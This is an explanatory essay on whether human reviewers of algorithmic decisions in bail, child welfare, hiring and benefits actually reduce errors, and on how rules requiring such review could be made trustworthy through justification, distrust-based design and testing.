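In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received a risk score in some cases and not in others. The score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and a later analysis found that following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to a judge. How much a human reviewer helps depends partly on how good the algorithm is, and these scores use only a few facts about each person.

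### Screeners who caught faulty scores

Some of the best evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff have had a score from 1 to 20 to help choose cases since August 2016. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones and looked at what the staff did.

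Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were usually justified. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

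Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of the cases marked as very high risk, and 57 percent of the cases marked that way by mistake. Needing approval may have discouraged them from dropping a case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test whether the staff were more accurate than a properly working tool. The corrected score is only a prediction, and most of the miscalculations were small. But the staff were experienced and making real decisions, and they did not follow the score blindly.

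They also had the information and experience to question it. They had heard the caller, had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and could look up the family's records, which still contained the history that the tool had miscounted. The official who signs the woman's refusal would be in much the same position if she had time to open the file, which contains the employer's letter.

Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less than half as often when a human had reviewed them. Reviewers may have prevented many errors here too, but this evidence is harder to interpret because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with.

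### Reviewers and unequal treatment

A reviewer can also make decisions less fair by departing from the algorithm for some groups more than for others. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict criminal defendants' behavior with the help of a risk score. The workers' predictions were less accurate than the score alone. The score also led them to estimate higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

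These were laypeople, but some judges have behaved similarly. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky's reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the gap widened statewide, but it did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because judges there were more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same high scores.

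Other reviewers made no difference to fairness or improved it. In Allegheny County, staff were about as willing to follow the tool for Black children as for white ones. In an earlier draft of the study of bail judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) reported that overrides by the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm generally narrowed the gap in release rates between white and nonwhite defendants of equal risk, while the other judges' overrides widened it.

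In three experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

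The European Commission's research center has tested whether human reviewers stop a discriminatory program. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two real people, deciding which one to hire for a short arithmetic task or which one to lend money to. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed well or repaid more. Some decided alone, while others got advice from either a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

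The professionals followed the fair program and the generic program equally often. Those who decided without advice favored women and Germans. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while professionals advised by the generic program discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants chose the applicant with the much better grade only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the program every time. They were not simply deferring to the computer, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion. People overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. In interviews afterward, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

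The experiment is closer to a reviewer's work than most, because the participants were professionals and 55 percent often used such systems in their jobs. But it took place online, and participants were paid a few euros, got no feedback, and had little guidance on when to override the system. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, presents the study as a case for "going beyond only 'Human' checks".

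### Do the older results apply to current AI?

Most of the court evidence concerns scores simple enough to calculate by hand. The best evidence on newer systems comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents carried out the review, which updates automatically as new experiments appear. It excludes simple predictive models and shares almost no studies with the 2024 review, but the pattern is the same. In the October 2026 results, humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI.

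The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The review also included only peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models much weaker than today's. Better models would probably be harder for a reviewer to improve on, because they would make fewer errors for her to find.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In-Mind cites research in which people had trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially with more advanced systems. A risk score gives a reviewer only a number to accept or reject, whereas a language model can add a fluent explanation of why the woman's back pay counts as income. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together. People gained more from AI that gave explanations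 in the 2026 review, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Information that only the reviewers have may also matter less with current models. The successful bail judges considered circumstances that the score left out, and the Allegheny staff had heard the phone call. A current model can read a letter or a transcript, so an official who reviews its work would need some other source of information, such as a conversation with the claimant.

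Training might help reviewers, but it has to address the kind of error they make. The Military Academy participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* showed less automation bias than the public but no less algorithm aversion. Their training may explain the lower automation bias, but the study concludes that reducing one kind of error does not automatically reduce the other.

### Losing the skill to review

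Reviewers may also get worse at the job because the AI does most of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper on industrial automation. Operators were supposed to take over when the automatic system failed, but they lost the skills they needed because they seldom used them.

There is some evidence from medicine that people may get worse at a task after using AI for it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors were specialists who had each performed thousands of examinations. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent a few months afterward. Patients or workloads may have changed in the meantime, so AI may not explain the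 whole drop.

People who start with AI may never acquire the skill. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that high school students in Turkey who practiced math with a standard chatbot did much better during practice than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this loss.

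De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same concern about Allegheny County, asking whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would catch faulty scores as well as earlier hires did. They could not tell from their data, which ended in 2017. The question can't be settled from the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled either, because the 2026 review does not establish what happens to people's skills over the longer term.

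In the benefits office, the risk is greatest if the program decides the routine claims and passes only the difficult ones to officials. A new official would then have to judge difficult claims without having learned what a routine one looks like. The office could have officials decide some routine claims without seeing the program's recommendation, but then the program would save less time.

### When reviewers can be expected to help

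Green concludes that the "vast majority of research" suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. That conclusion is reasonable for reviewers who see the same data that a fairly accurate program uses and have to sign every decision. It is too sweeping for the staff in Allegheny County and the best bail judges, who improved some decisions because they had relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

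Human review is therefore most likely to protect people when reviewers have such information and enough time and authority to act on it. It is also more likely to do so if they can do the task at least as well as the program. If they can't, the office may still be able to assign them the cases the program handles poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues found that only 3 of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. The results were promising, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, although this does not prove that it caused them.

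Limiting which claims a person reviews could reduce errors. When the official who corrects half of the program's errors but overturns 10 percent of its correct decisions reviewed all 1,000 claims, errors rose from 100 to 140. Suppose she instead reviews only the 200 claims whose files contain a letter or another document that the program cannot read, and that 60 of the 100 errors are among them. At the same rates, she corrects 30 of those errors and overturns 14 of the 140 correct decisions, so the total falls to 84.

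The woman's claim would be one of the 200 because of her employer's letter. If the office later bought a program that could read letters, it would have to find out again where the errors were and whether its officials could recognize them.

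## Is it wrong for a rule to reassure more than it protects?

In most experiments, even a brief human review made a decision seem fairer, but reviewers who knew no more than the program often added errors. Critics of human-in-the-loop rules think this combination is harmful. Defenders reply that a claimant may be owed a human review for reasons that have little to do with errors.

Critics such as Green argue that reviewers cannot reliably correct an algorithm, although legislators and the public believe they can. In Green's account, this belief leads governments to adopt flawed algorithms that they should have improved or abandoned. When such an algorithm harms someone, the official who reviewed the decision takes the blame, while the agency's leaders and the company that sold the system escape it.

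### Does a reviewer make bad systems acceptable?

The first step is too sweeping, because some reviewers catch errors, especially when they have information the program lacks. The second fits the experiments on reassurance, though they tested members of the public, not legislators. The third is harder to test, because it depends on what governments would have done without a reviewer.

Some laws do make permission depend on human review. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Agencies also cite human review when they defend a system. Green describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to help decide what support jobseekers should get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it called the result only a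 "second opinion" that a human had to review. An agency that can switch between these descriptions gets credit for the algorithm's accuracy without having to prove it.

Green finds the same problem in the *Loomis* case on risk scores in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If a score may be used only when it doesn't affect the sentence, there is no reason to use it. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, which brings back the court's concerns about errors and due process. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

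Green applies this reasoning to every system that relies on staff to overrule it. If a program is too inaccurate to trust, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If it ignores something important, the agency should add the missing factor. This is good advice for a benefits office whose program cannot read letters, if the office can get one that can. It is less helpful when a case depends on something nobody foresaw.

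These examples show that governments defend their algorithms by pointing to the human reviewer, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithms without one. Brazil removed the requirement for a human reviewer and let automated decisions go ahead. Public opposition can stop a system, however. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. Reassurance from a human reviewer might have kept the tool in use, but it could also keep a bad system in use.

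### Humans who only seem to decide

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps the results. In one example, border police receive the names of airline passengers whom an algorithm flags as likely criminals. Formally, an officer decides whether to search each passenger. But a European border guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveler is legitimate, and Wagner thinks officers are very unlikely to ignore the algorithm's suggestions. The police also use the searches to test the algorithm, which gives them another reason to search everyone it flags. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the system, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often officers decline to search.

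Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer has too little time, training, support, information or authority. She has to adapt to the system, when its designers should have adapted it to her, and she carries a lot of legal liability if something goes wrong. Liability usually goes with power, but Wagner suspects that organizations sometimes include a human mainly to have someone who is liable. An official who signs 600 refusals a week, spending ten seconds on each, would show several of these signs even if she could open every file and change every result. Wagner would apply the legal rules for full automation to her decisions.

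Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate whether a human influences a decision from whether one appears to. They name the four resulting possibilities as follows. The examples come from the benefits office.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to take part** | *Manifest humanity:* the official decides the claim and signs the letter. | *Skeuomorphic humanity:* the official signs the letter but cannot change the program's decision. |
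| **No human appears to take part** | *Faux automation:* the official decides the claim, but the letter looks like a computer printout. | *Full automation:* the program decides the claim, and the letter makes this clear. |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of the same thing, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. A person can also be a skeuomorph. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who listens to a driver's problem and then says she has no authority to make an exception. Her presence encourages the driver to argue with someone who cannot help. It also discourages public debate about whether a program should make these decisions, because people who think officials make them have no reason to raise the question.

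Faux automation is the opposite deception. Google's Duplex was an automated assistant that booked appointments by phone, but in 2019 Google admitted that humans had started about a quarter of its calls and stepped in during about 15 percent of the others. Users of the expenses app Expensify had been willing to share private details with software but not with strangers, and they were dismayed to learn that online workers were transcribing receipts they thought no person would read.

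Faux automation also misdirects complaints. If an official refuses a claim out of prejudice but the refusal looks computer-generated, the claimant may campaign against computers, even though a computer might have treated her better.

Appearances can deserve protection for their own sake. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out, American judges must withdraw from a case if they merely seem biased, because the appearance of bias would damage confidence in the courts. But a judge who withdraws deceives no one, while a letter describing a review that nobody carried out gives the claimant a false belief about her own case, and she may rely on that belief when she decides whether to appeal.

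### Who takes the blame?

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from M. C. Elish, who compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Crootof and colleagues distinguish it from a "liability sponge", Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a human who absorbs liability. A moral crumple zone absorbs liability in order to shield something else, which may include the people who designed, bought or installed the system.

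Green gives an example from Detroit, where the police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

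Junior staff do not always take the blame. The official inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme mainly blamed ministers and senior public servants, but that outcome took years and a royal commission, which few claimants can expect. In ordinary lawsuits over robot accidents, American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable, according to Crootof and colleagues.

According to Green, human oversight would reduce the accountability of leaders even if reviewers were good at their jobs. That is possible, but good reviewers would also leave fewer people with a reason to blame anyone. Green's objection is most serious when a reviewer has little power to prevent the harm. Wagner wants responsibility to match power, and points to European aviation rules under which organizations should not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, except in cases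 of gross negligence.

### Nine reasons to include a human

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a legislator might want a human to play. The last column of the table is about an official who signs refusals without opening the files.

| Role | What the human does | Does it depend on fewer errors? | Does an unread signature achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | Fixes mistakes and bias, and adjusts for individual circumstances | Yes | No |
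| **Resilience** | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Only when the system fails | No |
| **Justificatory** | Gives reasons for the decision | No | No, because she has not considered any |
| **Dignitary** | Shows respect for the person concerned | No | Hardly, because she knows nothing about the person |
| **Accountability** | Takes responsibility for the decision | No | In name only |
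| **Stand-in** | Proves that somebody has done something about automation | No | Yes |
| **Friction** | Slows the system down | No | By a few seconds per claim |
| **Warm body** | Keeps a job | No | Yes |
| **Interface** | Connects the system with the people who use it | No | No, because she never speaks to them |

Only the corrective role requires the human to reduce errors in everyday decisions. In every other role except resilience, a human could succeed even if the number of errors stayed the same. Friction, for example, can limit harm by reducing how many decisions a system makes in an hour. Crootof and colleagues add that a legislator may want a human for the sake of other values, even if the system performs worse. Experiments in which reviewers add errors therefore don't by themselves prove that a rule has failed.

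But several of these roles do nothing for the claimant. An official who signs without reading fully performs only two of them, serving as a symbol and drawing a salary, and neither helps her. The roles that could help her require the official to do some work. To give honest reasons, the official must know why the program recommended refusal. Otherwise, as Crootof and colleagues warn, the explanation is a rationalization after the fact. Officials can fairly be held responsible only if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

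The claim that involving a human is respectful in itself comes closest to justifying reviews that never change a decision. But a person who objects to being reduced to a number gains little if an official looks at the same number for ten seconds. If dignity requires somebody to consider her as a person, then dignity is a reason to oppose rubber-stamping.

### Judging the individual case

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, the idea that each case deserves a decision on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalization from them. Individual justice differs from accuracy, because a program that predicts fraud could be right about 99 of every 100 claimants with a certain history and still have judged the hundredth by what the others did.

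Geddes (2022) applies a similar argument to courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. Predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally relied on carefully evaluating each individual. Geddes therefore considers judges' growing use of these algorithms incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

Officials generalize too, and to some extent they should, because similar claims deserve similar treatment. How much individual justice matters also depends on the decision. It matters less in deciding whether a payment counts as income, which is mostly a question about the rules, than in deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the office, which is a judgment about her.

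In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat worries that a society that hands moral and political decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them well, because people learn to make good choices by making them. This could be a reason to keep officials even if claimants didn't care whether a human decided their case, but an official who signs refusals without reading them gets no practice in judgment.

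### When reassurance helps people

Reassurance can be legitimate. In-Mind compares a human whose role is purely symbolic to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone. The picture makes a new process feel familiar and does no harm as long as the payment works. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues likewise accept that a care robot might comfort ill or elderly people by seeming human. An agency has a good reason to overcome distrust if it keeps people away from a system that would help them.

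Even false reassurance can do more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 people qualify for help with rent, but 100 of them do not apply because they distrust the program. The program wrongly refuses 90 of the 900 who apply, and 45 of those appeal and win. The 100 who never applied and the 45 who did not appeal go without help, 145 people in all.

The office now promises that an official will personally review every claim, but she will sign them without reading them. The promise persuades 60 of the 100 to apply. The program wrongly refuses 96 of the 960 applicants, and because those 96 believe in the review, only a quarter of them appeal. The number of people left without help falls to 112: 72 who did not appeal and 40 who never applied. If the promise had persuaded only 10 people to apply, that number would have risen to about 158.

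Even in the better case, more than 20 people who would have appealed and won gave up because the office told them something false. They lost their rent money, without being asked, so that others would apply. Someone who cares only about the total could accept this, but if the office owes each claimant the truth about her case, it is wrong whatever the total. The office could also reassure people honestly, by having the official read the files or by publishing how often the program is wrong and how to appeal.

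### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. The argument concerns decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail. Huq notes that American due process law requires a procedure to keep errors acceptably rare overall, not to reach the correct result for every person. Machines often make fewer errors than people.

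Huq also does not accept that a human necessarily treats people with more dignity. Someone who claims welfare may have to reveal her problems to a stranger who judges her quickly and perhaps dislikes her, and she might prefer a machine. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

The hardest case for this argument is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. She seems to be exactly the kind of claimant who needs a human reviewer.

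Huq replies that any right given to Catherine Taylor would also go to "Elizabeth Taylor", an invented claimant whom the program has correctly refused. A reviewer cannot easily tell the two apart, and the people who appeal may be the better educated or better off rather than those with the best case. Huq also points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making the sentencing guidelines advisory. Huq would rather spend the money on testing the program and correcting its data, which would also help people who never appeal.

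Huq therefore tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards of performance. Green and Huq disagree about much else, but both would rather repair a bad algorithm than ask a reviewer to make up for its flaws.

Huq doubts that individual justice requires a human either, because a program can use detailed evidence about one person and an official can rely on generalizations. But Huq concedes that guesses based only on how often something happens, though good enough for predictions, are a worse basis for holding people responsible for what they have done. In an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably guess that it is blue now, but someone who looks at it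 has evidence that depends on the actual color. When the first kind of guess is used to judge people's conduct, it would be the same whether or not they had done the thing in question, so it gives them no reason to behave well. By this reasoning, a high fraud score might justify a closer look at a claimant, but not an accusation.

Huq makes a strong case against reviewers who know nothing the program does not, and against assuming that a human is always kinder. Huq's response to Catherine Taylor's case is less convincing. It compares her to people who are wrongly convicted, since criminal trials also tolerate some errors. But convicted people can appeal. A low error rate does not justify making someone live with a mistake she can prove, and better data next year comes too late for a woman about to lose her home. She needs a way to have her own case corrected. A second program might provide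 that if it could read her evidence, so her need does not by itself establish a right to a human.

### An official who listens but changes nothing

Suppose the woman with the back pay files an appeal. An official listens to her for half an hour, reads her employer's letter and upholds the refusal, as the official has done in every appeal so far.

If the official has no power to change the result, the woman gets a chance to speak and perhaps an explanation. People value both, even when they speak too late to make a difference. But if the office called the meeting a review, she was misled, like the driver who argues with the clerk, and she might otherwise have gone straight to a tribunal.

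If the official does have the power, it matters whether the refusal was right. A claimant who is over the limit has had a hearing that could have succeeded and been given a reason she can dispute, so she has been treated properly even though the result is the same. But the woman with the back pay qualifies, so the official has failed her. In one respect the official has done worse than the program, which was never given her letter.

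A claimant cannot tell from one meeting which kind of official she has met, but the official's record can help. If the program is right in a share *p* of cases and the official corrects a share *c* of its errors, the chance that she changes nothing in *n* cases is:

(1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*)ⁿ

This assumes that each case is independent and that she never overturns a correct decision. If the program is 90 percent accurate and she corrects half of its errors, she has only a 0.6 percent chance of changing nothing in 100 cases. Changing nothing would then be strong evidence that she is not really reviewing them. If the program is 98 percent accurate, the chance is 37 percent after 100 cases but only 0.2 percent after 600. Wagner's demand that reviewers regularly disagree with the machine is therefore unfair to a careful official with an accurate program, unless the office looks at many of her cases.

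### Which criticisms survive?

Not every rule that reassures people more than it protects them is objectionable. An official who explains a correct refusal and takes responsibility for it has done something worthwhile, even if she prevents no errors. Suspicion about legislators' motives is also a weak reason to reject such rules, because a rule adopted for bad motives can still help a claimant. In 1977, for example, French Communist senators voiced the suspicion that such rules exist to entrench automation.

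The objection to deception still holds despite these replies. Nobody can defend a false claim of human review by appealing to dignity or the right to a hearing, because the claimant has received neither. Reassurance may do more good than harm overall, but it does not make the claim true or compensate people who gave up an appeal because they believed it.

Green's argument about flawed algorithms also applies when a legislature has allowed a program only because it expects a reviewer to catch the errors. If the reviewer does not catch them, the reason for allowing the program is gone, even if she listens politely. The argument is weaker when the program would have been acceptable without a reviewer and her job is to explain its decisions.

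The complaint about blame holds wherever a reviewer has more responsibility than power. The defenders' own argument supports it, because an answerable official is valuable to a claimant only if that official could have decided differently. If the office gives a reviewer ten seconds per claim and then disciplines her for missing the employer's letter, it punishes her without holding the managers who set her pace accountable.

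## What would make a human review rule deserve trust?

A human review rule deserves trust if somebody has checked that reviewers do what the rule expects of them, and if something changes when they don't. In 2022, Green found no policy that required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before using it on the public.

### Evidence first, then a vote

Green would require agencies to publish a written justification for any algorithm they want to use in high-stakes decisions, then get approval from the public or an elected body. This approach, which Green calls institutional oversight, moves the burden from the official who signs the decisions to the leaders who chose the algorithm.

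The agency would first have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in open, rigorous tests. Humans should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. If the decision needs little discretion, a reliable algorithm can handle most of it, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, humans decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. A benefits office might let a program add up income but not judge whether a claimant meant to deceive the office.

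An agency that plans to rely on reviewers would also have to show that they can do the job. Green suggests quick online experiments with laypeople to find out where people and the program work poorly together, followed by laboratory experiments with practitioners. The agency could test, for example, whether officials catch more errors if they record their own decision before they see the program's. Once the program was in use, the agency would track overrides and check them for racial disparities.

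Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of how the vote could work. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments to report to the council on how they would use and govern a surveillance technology. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take public comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations.

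But a public vote can go wrong. Flint gave up an effective tool for finding bad water pipes under pressure from residents, and experiments suggest that voters might accept a program because of a reviewer who does very little. The published evidence is meant to prevent this, but Laux warns that such reports can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a fair result is. The agency would also have to pay for two rounds of experiments and a public review before the program could save any money. Green adds that effective reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose.

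### Building in distrust

Laux starts from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's paradox that people can trust a democracy because it is built on distrust of its officials. Democracies hold regular elections, divide power and let citizens sue the government in case officials abuse their position. Sztompka argues that these precautions act as "insurance for those who would be ready to risk trust". Laux would apply the same suspicion to human reviewers, who may lack the competence to do their job or have reasons to do it badly.

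These problems differ according to when the reviewer acts. Laux calls people who can shape the original decision first-degree overseers, and people who can only correct it afterward second-degree overseers. The official who signs refusals is in the first group. She needs to understand rent claims and may be short of time. Appeal officials and auditors are in the second group. An auditor may need statistics more than knowledge of benefits, and may go easy on a company, hoping to be hired again.

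Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six. The examples below apply them to the benefits office, and the last two columns give the effects Laux expects.

| Principle | At the benefits office | Competence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Justification** | The office shows that its reviewers can do their job. | Better | Better |
| **Periodical mandates** | Outside auditors serve a fixed term and are then replaced. | Possibly worse | Better |
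| **Collective decisions** | Three officials decide a disputed claim together. | Probably better | Better |
| **Limited powers** | No single auditor has the last word on the program. | Probably better | Better |
| **Legal accountability** | Claimants can appeal, and can sue over negligent review. | Better | Better |
| **Transparency** | The office publishes who reviews claims and how well they do it. | Better | Better |

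Limits on terms of office and powers apply only to people who correct decisions afterward. The principles can also conflict, since an auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the program with her. Groups can judge better than individuals when their members' errors cancel out, but they can also amplify a shared error. Laux notes that the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match guards against bad motives better than against mistakes, because two people are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out.

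These predictions come from democratic theory, and Laux did not test them. The predictions about competence are also less certain than those about incentives, although many reviewers in the experiments failed because they lacked competence. The cost would range from very little for publishing figures the office already collects to two extra salaries for a panel of three.

### Designing the job around the person

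In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its human operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late for anyone to react.

Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators treat the human and the machine as one system. Regulators would first state what the human is for, because each role needs different powers. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who only explains decisions needs to know how the program reached them. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter supervision for companies that state the human's role honestly and fines for those that refuse.

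American railroad rules for systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident show how detailed such regulation can be. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time so that she keeps track of what the train is doing. The system must warn her early enough to act and show her what it has done and why. Urgent information must appear in the center of her view, and the display can use no more than seven colors. Companies must also keep a log of hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. A benefits office could likewise record how many errors it expects its officials to catch.

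Nuclear regulators learned a similar lesson from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when an instrument indicated that an open valve was closed. Some applicants for a reactor permit must now show that their control room reflects the latest research on how people work with machines, and the regulator's design guidelines run to 563 pages. Manufacturers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. Under official guidance, they should consider dim light, noise and other conditions of actual use.

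Good design is not enough if the organization punishes people for using their judgment. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company behind one such score, NarxCare, says the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. An official faces a milder version of this conflict if her manager questions her decisions only when she overrules the algorithm.

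Crootof and colleagues admit that regulation this heavy may not be worth the cost where mistakes do not kill people. Their examples also have simple goals, such as preventing crashes. A regulator would find it much harder to measure whether an official had protected a claimant's dignity. They call the examples successful, but they describe what the rules require without measuring how many accidents the rules have prevented.

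### Testing the reviewers

A regulator could test the results of human review rather than prescribe every detail of the reviewer's job. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed that the AI Act require such tests for every high-risk use. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

In a benefits office, an independent examiner can measure an official's net effect on errors by rechecking only the claims where she overruled the program, because those are the only outcomes she changed. The examiner should not know which answer came from the program. If 60 of 100 overrides were right and 40 were wrong, she prevented 60 errors and added 40.

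To estimate how many errors she misses, which her overrides do not show, the office could add invented claims containing known mistakes to her queue and count how many mistakes she catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If she caught 60 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. But planted claims contain only mistakes that somebody thought of, and a reviewer may be most valuable in cases that nobody foresaw.

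Tests can also show how to help reviewers. Walter describes a 2022 online experiment, conducted with Biermann and Horton, in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. When the researchers explained the algorithm, more participants noticed the bias, but their decisions did not improve. Feedback on past decisions helped them both notice the bias and decide better. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task and the algorithm stay the same. A benefits office could give reviewers some feedback from appeals, but it would have to recheck a sample of unchallenged refusals to find the wrongful ones among them.

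Supporters of testing disagree about what should happen when human review fails a test. Walter would limit or prohibit human oversight that did not prevent harm. The article in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for randomized trials, says the system should not be used in its current form if reviewers cannot prevent its biases. For the woman with the back pay, the first approach could mean that the program runs without a reviewer, while the second could mean that an official handles her case without that program. The choice should depend on whether the program is good enough on its own, so the test has to measure that too.

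*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why regulators may prefer a checklist. An auditor can quickly confirm that an official has been trained and that the system has a stop button, but neither proves that the official catches errors. Experiments can provide better evidence, but they need specialists, may have to be repeated after an update or a change of staff, and may produce results that don't apply to another office. The paper suggests using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

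Some decisions also lack a correct answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose developer considers it fair if it selects women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. If the program invites four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An employer could still judge the process fair, and European courts have relied more on context than on fixed percentages. A tester therefore could not simply mark an overseer wrong for approving the list.

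Proving after the fact that a particular official deferred to the computer is harder still. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision is rarely enough proof and re-creating the conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could check time stamps for signs that officials weren't paying attention. A developer who wants to avoid blame also has a reason to make officials doubt correct results.

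### Finding out why review fails

A test may show that an official misses half of the errors, but not why. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to look for the cause. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they list what a reviewer needs to achieve this. She must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would solve the problem must be available.

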